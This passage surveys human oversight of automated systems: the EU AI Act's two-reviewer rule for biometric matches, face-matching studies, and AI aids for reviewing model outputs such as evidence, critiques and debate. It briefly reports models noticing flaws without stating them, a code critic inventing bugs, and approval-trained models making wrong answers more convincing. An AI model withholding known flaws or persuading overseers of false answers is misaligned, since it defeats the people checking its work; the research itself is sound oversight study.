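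The article adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face caught on camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. EU or national law can also lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics.

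Article 14 assumes that a competent person who knows a system's weaknesses can tell when to overrule it. The experiments give this limited support, because a general warning doesn't help a reviewer work out which answers are wrong. Knowing the error rate made Barragan's reviewers more cautious. Carragher's participants also knew their system's error rate, but they still accepted almost half of its errors and overruled correct verdicts more often than wrong ones.

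How much a second reviewer helps again depends on whether the two make different mistakes. When Howard's volunteers saw a "same person" label, they accepted 25% of the pairs that showed two people and 72% of those that showed one. If two such reviewers erred independently and both had to agree, they would accept only 6% of the false matches, but also only 52% of the true ones. Their joint d′ would be about 1.6, compared with 1.24 for one reviewer.

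Two real reviewers would probably gain less than that, because people tend to find the same pairs of strangers alike. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, separate groups' average ratings of the mismatched pairs correlated at about .9. Averaging smooths out individual differences, so two particular reviewers would agree less closely, but their errors would still be far from independent.

Detroit's procedure already had three staff members approve the lead. It is unclear whether the second and third looked at all 73 candidates or only at the face their colleague had chosen. If "separately" in Article 14 means only that two people sign at different times, the rule probably would not have protected Woodruff. It would offer more protection if each reviewer compared the picture with several candidates without knowing which one the system or a colleague preferred, and could answer "none of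 them". Even then, both reviewers would be judging likeness, so police would still need another kind of evidence before an arrest.

### Evidence, verdicts and explanations for AI answers

An AI assistant can help someone review a language model's answer by looking up sources, saying whether the answer is right, or explaining why. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), a study by Sophie Bridgers, Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compared these kinds of help for people checking whether AI-written statements were factually correct. The assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. They were better at judging when to trust it if it showed only search results and relevant evidence.

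The researchers also used the assistant's confidence without showing it to anyone. They accepted the AI's ratings where it was confident and used human ratings where it wasn't, which was more accurate than using either kind of rating alone. As in face matching, dividing the work by a fixed rule worked better than having reviewers weigh the advice themselves. The rule depends on the AI being more accurate when it is confident, so developers would need to keep testing whether this holds as models change.

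An explanation that supports a wrong answer can leave people worse off than no help. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) tested this with 80 crowdworkers in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Some checked claims with passages from a search system and others with a language model's explanation. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the group with explanations worked faster, but they tended to believe the explanations even when they were wrong.

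Showing one explanation for why a claim was true and another for why it was false reduced this problem, though it didn't make people more accurate than the search results did. Combining the search results with an explanation brought no further gain either. Similarly, links helped more than explanations in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues.

Evidence has drawbacks too. It takes longer to read than a verdict, and an assistant that selects the passages can leave out the one the reviewer needs.

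### Written critiques

Critiques differ from other aids because they point out what might be wrong. In an early experiment at OpenAI, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, William Saunders and colleagues (2022) had a language model write critiques of summaries. Reviewers who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than reviewers who worked alone. They found more even in summaries that people had written to be misleading. However, the experiment counted flaws, and a reviewer can list more flaws without getting better at telling good summaries from bad ones.

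The researchers also noticed that models could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without stating the flaw in a critique. Reviewers who see no criticism therefore can't conclude that the model detected no flaws.

OpenAI later trained a critic for computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues report that it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. For naturally occurring errors, judges preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also described bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Teams of a person and the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

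This is a better result than the one for face matching, where the person usually made the system's answer worse. The difference probably depends on what the reviewer can check. A programmer who is told that line 40 fails on an empty list can run the program with an empty list, but a border officer who is told "different people" can only look at the same two faces again. A critique of an essay or a safety argument may give the reviewer as little to check as the officer's label does. We can't tell whether such a critique helped from which critiques judges prefer, because judges may like a confident criticism whether or not it is right.

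### Debate between two models

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each model is meant to expose the other's false claims, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

In the first experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), people wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer to questions about long texts. Judges who had not read the full text were no more accurate with the arguments than without them, but short extracts that people had selected from the text improved their accuracy. Adding a round of replies in a follow-up study made no difference.

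In a later study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't see. The models could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges who saw the debates reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for judges who had only the question and the possible answers.

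That comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because the unaided judges saw none of the story. A fairer comparison is with a single adviser, who can also quote from the text but argues for only one answer, which may be wrong. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) made that comparison with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser. An opponent therefore seems to add something beyond the quotations, although less than the gap between 60% and 88%.

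More recent work looks at questions on which judges already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judgements were 4–10% more accurate with a debate between two AI models than with advice from one. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs most, but it also helped people who had started out sceptical.

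Debate may also change the effect of training models to be persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, whereas the models that Wen and colleagues trained for approval, without an opponent, made wrong answers more convincing. But Khan's team mostly selected persuasive arguments from several drafts, which exploits a judge's weaknesses much less than long training would. Even with an opponent, debaters could learn to exploit mistakes that the judge makes about both sides' arguments, or mistakes that neither side gains by pointing out.

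### Which aids add information?

An aid adds information if it gives reviewers something new that they can check. Genuine quotations, search results, provenance records and failing test cases all do this. A similarity score also does this, to a lesser extent, because it shows which of the system's verdicts are doubtful.

A machine verdict with no explanation or evidence can be a very good cue, and most reviewers in these experiments would have done better by copying it. But a reviewer who copies the verdict also copies its errors, and a wrong verdict looks exactly like a right one. A fluent explanation has the same weakness and also gives the reviewer a reason to stop checking. Citations also become surface cues when reviewers don't open them.

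Critiques and debates can help or hurt human review. They help when they point the reviewer to a line of code or a passage that settles the matter, but much less when the reviewer can only compare how convincing the arguments sound. The value of a second human opinion depends on whether the second reviewer has seen the first opinion and whether they are looking at different evidence.
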